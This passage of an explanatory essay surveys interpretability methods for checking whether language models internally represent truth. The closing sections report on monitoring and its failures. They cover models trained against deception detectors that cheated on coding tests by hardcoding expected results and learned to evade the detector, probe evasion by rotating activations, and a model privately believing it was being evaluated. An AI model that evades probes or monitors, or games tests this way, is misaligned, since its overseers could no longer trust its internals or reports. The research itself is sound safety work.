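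Steering directions for broad properties have kept roughly half to two thirds of their effect when transferred between model families. If developers passed a direction from each release to the next and every step kept 60% of the effect, about 22% would remain after three steps. They could avoid this compounding loss by fitting a map directly from the original model to each new one, but someone would have to keep the original running, and it may become a poorer reference as models change.

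With losses this large, a carried direction is better for confirming that a mechanism exists than for ruling it out.

### A recipe with a pass mark

A recipe specifies a search and a test. To search for the truth target, a researcher could train probes at every layer on statements labelled true or false. To test the result, they could swap the representation of a true claim with that of a matched false one, which should change the model's answer accordingly.

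The pass mark needs as much care as the search. Suppose the target covers several kinds of prompt, and $F_g$ is the share of prompts of kind $g$ on which the swap changes the answer as predicted. Developers could require

$$\min_g F_g \ge 0.8.$$

Suppose the shares are 0.98 for plain claims, 0.96 for negated claims, 0.94 for unusual wordings and 0.40 when the user insists on the wrong answer. The average is 0.82, so the model would pass if the average had to be at least 0.8, for example, although its truth representation usually fails to drive the answer when the user insists on the wrong one. The model would fail if the lowest share had to meet the same threshold.

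A search can also find a passing candidate by chance. In a model with 80 layers, trying ten settings per layer produces 800 candidates. If each has a 1% chance of passing without representing truth, about eight will pass. Developers should set the passing score before they search, and test the winning candidate on prompts they didn't use to choose it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that carries over to other models, although the trained copies it produces don't. One copy of the model being studied learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The researchers trained a separate pair for each of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku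 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the descriptions became more informative during training in all three.

When the team audited Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't separately reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods. A recipe for the truth target would need a similar independent check.

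Developers have to repeat the search for every model, and they need labels for the cases that matter. If the search fails, the mechanism may be absent or the search may have missed it. Developers could reject any model in which they can't find the mechanism. This would sometimes reject a good model, but it would put the burden of proof on the developer.

### An algorithm, compared without being described

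Requiring a particular algorithm is more demanding than requiring a particular representation, and finding out which algorithm a model runs normally takes a lot of work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models run the same algorithm without identifying it.

Their idea is that an algorithm has many possible implementations. If models A and B run the same one, B is just another implementation of A's algorithm, and its hidden states should be no further from A's than those of A's other implementations are. The test has four steps:

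1. In each model, find components that have no effect on how it performs the task.
2. Create variants of each model by changing those components. The variants should run the same algorithm as the original, because only irrelevant parts have changed.
3. Run two variants of A and one of B on the same inputs. Measure the distance between two sets of hidden states by how badly a linear map predicts each set from the other.
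4. Record whether the first variant of A is closer to the other variant of A than to B. Then do the same with the two models' roles exchanged.

After $n$ rounds there have been $2n$ comparisons. If $s$ is the number in which a model was closer to its own variant (counting ties), the score is

$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Suppose 10 rounds give 20 comparisons. If a model is closer to its own variant in 11 of them, the score is 0.9, because the two models are almost impossible to tell apart. If that happens in 19, the score is 0.1.

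Sun and Toneva tested whether the score tracks real differences by building transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six solutions to the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one by counting how many numbers in the list are smaller than each entry. They used a compiler to turn each solution into a transformer, then trained 100 varied models to preserve its algorithm. These models had two to six layers and were at least 96% accurate.

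Models with the same algorithm scored high, and models with different algorithms scored lower. The researchers then applied the test to the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 200 sentences and ten variants of each model. They made the variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuits with outputs from sentences in which the names were swapped. The last column of the table gives each average score as a share of comparisons, assuming that models were closer to their own variants at least half the time.

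| Comparison | Average congruity | Closer to its own variant |
|---|---|---|
| Within the group of sorting algorithms | 0.43 | 79% |
| Sorting and counting algorithms | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Models within one family (two families) | 0.73 and 0.92 | 64% and 54% |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 | 94% |

The within-family scores suggest that someone could study this task in Pythia-160M and apply the conclusions to Pythia-2.8B, which would save a lot of work. The scores are also consistent with the circuit studies of these models.

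The low score between families is harder to interpret. GPT-2 and Pythia solve the task by the same three broad steps, though some of their heads differ. The test may have picked up those differences, but it may also have picked up differences in architecture and training data unrelated to the task. The hand-built models varied in size but all came from the same procedure, so they don't rule this out. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. Sun and Toneva also could not fully explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

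The same score can also mean different things on different tasks. In another experiment, GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its labelling of parts of speech, which is higher than the average within the sorting group. A pass mark would have to be set for each task, using models known to be equivalent on that task and models known to differ.

### How abstract the algorithm should be

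Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar hidden states can show. Let $d_{\text{interp}}$ be the distance between the two algorithms' sets of implementations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ the distance between the two models' hidden states, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ the largest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm. If $e$ collects the approximation errors, then

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+e.$$

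A more abstract description allows more implementations, which makes $\kappa$ larger. If the algorithm is "give the right answer", any accurate model implements it, and similar hidden states guarantee nothing about how the model works. A description that fixes every detail of a circuit makes $\kappa$ zero, but almost no other model fits it. Denis Sutter and others have shown that the first problem can arise even with a detailed algorithm, if researchers can use arbitrarily complicated rules to match its steps to a network's activations. A target therefore has to limit which matching rules are allowed, as well as state the steps.

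The proofs assume that a linear map can predict each layer's hidden state from the model's output, and the output from the hidden state, with little error. This is a strong assumption, and early layers of a language model are unlikely to satisfy it. Where it holds, any two models with nearly the same outputs will also have hidden states that predict each other well, whatever algorithms the models run. The experiments therefore support the test better than the theory does.

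To use the test for the truth target, developers need a reference model whose truthful mechanism they have already confirmed. Equivalence alone doesn't identify the algorithm, so two models that both produce the answers graders prefer would pass. The prompts must include cases where truth and approval differ. The test takes less work than tracing a full circuit, because it only requires finding components that don't matter. But components that seem irrelevant one at a time can be essential together, as some connections in GPT-2 are, and changing them all at once could produce a variant that no longer runs the original algorithm.

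### A concept that every capable model is expected to have

The most ambitious way to state a target is to name only a concept and rely on the model to have it. John Wentworth's proposal "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, describes what developers could do if models reliably had the right concepts. It assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as input and looks for a plan to achieve it. A developer with good enough interpretability tools would find this process and the AI's internal concept for the desired goal, then rewire the search to use that concept as its goal.

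Wentworth argues that this rewiring would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system ends up with a different goal from the one its developers intended. Someone still has to choose the goal. Wentworth expects that developers would have to express it in the AI's own concepts, which might be easier for "what the user intends" than for "human values". They would probably have to repeat the rewiring during training so that a misaligned system doesn't form first. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could then be disastrous.

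The truth target requires less of a model, because a model can answer the Sydney question by recall and comparison, without searching over plans. The model must still have a concept of truth that developers can find, and a place in its computation where that concept can determine the answer.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the reason to expect shared concepts. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis starts from the claim that only a small amount of information about most systems matters far away from them. For example, a few quantities such as volume and energy predict much of how a container of gas will affect its surroundings, and the position of each molecule hardly matters. The hypothesis holds that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that other learners arrive at them too.

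If that is right, developers need much less information to specify a target. Suppose an AI has no concept of a human but does have "feathers" and "two-legged". A developer could start with "two-legged and without feathers", but would then have to exclude plucked chickens and would keep finding further exceptions. If the AI already has the concept of a human, the developer only needs to indicate which of its concepts that is.

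By a rough calculation, far fewer labels could be needed if the target is a concept the model already has. With no assumptions about which directions matter, a linear probe on hidden states of 8,192 numbers can usually fit any labels for 8,192 statements, so thousands of labels would guarantee nothing about the next statement. If truth is instead one of a million concepts the model already has, and each label eliminates half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels are enough. But labels only help if they separate truth from the concepts most similar to it. "What most people believe" matches the truth on nearly every easy question, so no number of easy questions would eliminate it.

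### When concepts can be translated

*Natural Latents* gives conditions under which one learner's concepts must be a function of another's. A *latent* is an unobserved variable that a learner uses to explain what it observes. It is natural if the parts of the data are roughly independent once you know its value, and if you can recover that value from any single part. For example, if you know a coin's bias, you learn nothing more about one long series of tosses by seeing another, and you can estimate the bias from either series. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee also holds approximately.

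Many facts seem to meet the conditions reasonably well. A learner could find out from an atlas, a news report or a government website that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But where most writers are wrong, most sources repeat the mistake, so a learner can recover the common belief from almost any of them, but not the truth. On these questions, where a truth target matters most, the theorem would support a shared concept of what people believe better than a shared concept of what is true.

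*An Ontology of Representations* accepts the mathematics but disputes the claim that the world generally satisfies its conditions. The essay argues that today's models converge because they learn from data that people collected with human instruments at a human scale. It adds that simple features such as edge detectors have a known best form, so their recurrence is weak evidence about more complex concepts. Two concepts can also agree in familiar cases but differ in others. For example, Newtonian and relativistic mass are different quantities that have nearly the same value at low speeds.

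For models trained on human text, it may not matter whether convergence comes from the world or from the data, since either would help a target carry over. The mass example is more worrying, because a new model could have a concept that matches ours on every claim people can check but differs on the harder claims people want the model to judge.

### Objections to retargeting

Most of the debate over Wentworth's proposal has been about search. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that considering many plans takes a lot of computation, so training will favour shortcuts. A model might compare ten plans, or a million, but the quality of the result would depend mostly on how it generated them. Changing the goal it uses to choose among them might then have little effect.

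Wentworth answered that shortcuts often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, you can use the straight-line distance to the destination as a guide, wherever the destination is. People can also apply the same general abilities to very different tasks at work. If a model solves a problem by repeatedly calling its search on smaller problems, developers would only need to change the goal of the outermost call. Shah came to think such a design was plausible, but still expected real systems to rely mostly on abilities tuned to their training.

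Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its methods for judging whether a move leads to a win would be of little use if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible. A retargeted AI might therefore lose to competitors whose methods suit their original goals. One reply was that developers with such good tools could retarget all the relevant AIs, and that pursuing the right goal inefficiently might be good enough.

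Shah's other objection also applies to the truth target. Some alignment methods benefit even from weak interpretability tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a judge, and one AI could point out that the other is internally representing how to make a pathogen. Retargeting can't use partial information like this because it needs both the goal and the search. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main points of disagreement.

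Nobody can check in advance that a future model will have the right concept. Once the model exists, developers still need a recipe for finding the concept and testing whether the model's answer depends on it. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives them a reason to expect to find the concept, but they would still have to run the test.

### Training a mechanism into place

Developers could also try to train a model so that a mechanism is easy to find. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains a model to concentrate an existing behaviour in a small circuit. Each round ranks the circuit's connections by their estimated effect and cuts the weakest, starting with the bottom 30%. Cutting a connection means replacing its signal with the one from a matched prompt that has a different answer. A small set of added weights then learns to reproduce the original model's outputs through the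 remaining connections. The procedure keeps the cut only if task accuracy falls by at most 5 percentage points and *perplexity*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rises by at most 5%. Otherwise, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours, including the "Mary and John" task, in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, training the weights gave a smaller circuit than the best one an established search method found without changing them. The average reduction was 8.1-fold. Without training, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 combinations, so the reduction came mainly from changing the model rather than from a better search.

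Small circuits allow much stricter tests. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of connections in 19 of them and found that 11 had no unnecessary connections. On the "Mary and John" task, removing the whole circuit from the adapted model reduced accuracy from 99% to 52%, about the level of guessing, while removing the same number of randomly chosen connections left it at 98%.

One experiment comes close to checking a mechanism-based target. Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that suppresses the repeated name and recorded how often the answer changed as the published algorithm predicts. It did so for 93% of prompt pairs in the condensed GPT-2 and 64.5% in the original. The comparison is biased towards the condensed model because the experiment used the same connections in both, but it still suggests that training can make a named intermediate step control the answer more reliably.

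Condensation gives each model its own circuit, so models don't have to share one, and the procedure needed no adjustment from one model to the next. It does require matched pairs of prompts and a separate training run for each behaviour. It also raised perplexity on text not used in the procedure by a median of 9%. A developer who wanted small circuits for hundreds of behaviours would also have to show that the circuits can coexist in one model, which these experiments didn't test.

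More importantly, condensation concentrates whatever the model already does, because the added weights learn to match the original outputs. If a model answers the Sydney question by predicting what a grader wants, the result may be a small, easily inspected circuit for pleasing graders. That would help developers detect the problem, but they would need different training to fix it.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler, in *BIRD*, try to transfer a desired property from a teacher model that already has it by training a student to match the structure of the teacher's representations. In image classification, this improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images by up to 18% over the next best method, even when the teacher was 25 times smaller than the student and had been trained on a much simpler dataset. Across more than 400 pairs of models, three measurable properties of the teacher's representations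 accounted for up to 85% of the variation in success. Combined with preference optimisation, the method also improved safety in language models.

For a truth target, a small model that developers have studied thoroughly could serve as the teacher for a larger one. But these results measure behaviour, and a student with the same structure as its teacher might not use it in the same way. Developers would still have to test the student by intervening on its internals.

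### When training spoils the measure

A model trained to pass an internal test may learn only to pass the test, an objection that Hubinger's acceptability predicate also faced. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that training against an ordinary linear probe usually just moves the activations to where the probe no longer detects them. Rotating the hidden states, for example, can do this without changing the model's behaviour.

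A counterargument in the same discussion is that the danger depends on how the probe is used in training. If its score only affects the reward for an action, training favors actions that don't trigger the probe, but doesn't directly favor disguising the activations behind the same action. This is weaker pressure than adjusting the weights directly to lower the score, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained models against deception detectors on coding tasks where the models could cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. Some models ended up honest, but others stayed deceptive and learned to evade the detector. Earlier studies had seen such evasion only in artificial settings that directly rewarded harmful outputs.

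Training on behaviour can hide a mechanism too. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained with "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test of the models' answers could have suggested that it was gone.

Developers could keep some tests out of training as a precaution. For example, they could train with one probe, then search for the feature again from scratch with new prompts and a different method. This protection weakens if they keep changing the training until the model passes, because they are then selecting for models that pass the second test. Targets that name components or fixed directions are especially vulnerable, since training can move the computation elsewhere in the model. A fresh search is harder to evade, but a search procedure with a known set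 of prompts can also become a training target.

Interpretability teams have been moving away from the complete explanations that a target stated over a precise algorithm would require. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

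The need for internal checks has grown. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for people to monitor. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into words, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Developers who adopt a truth target today would therefore need other safeguards for cases where the internal test is wrong.
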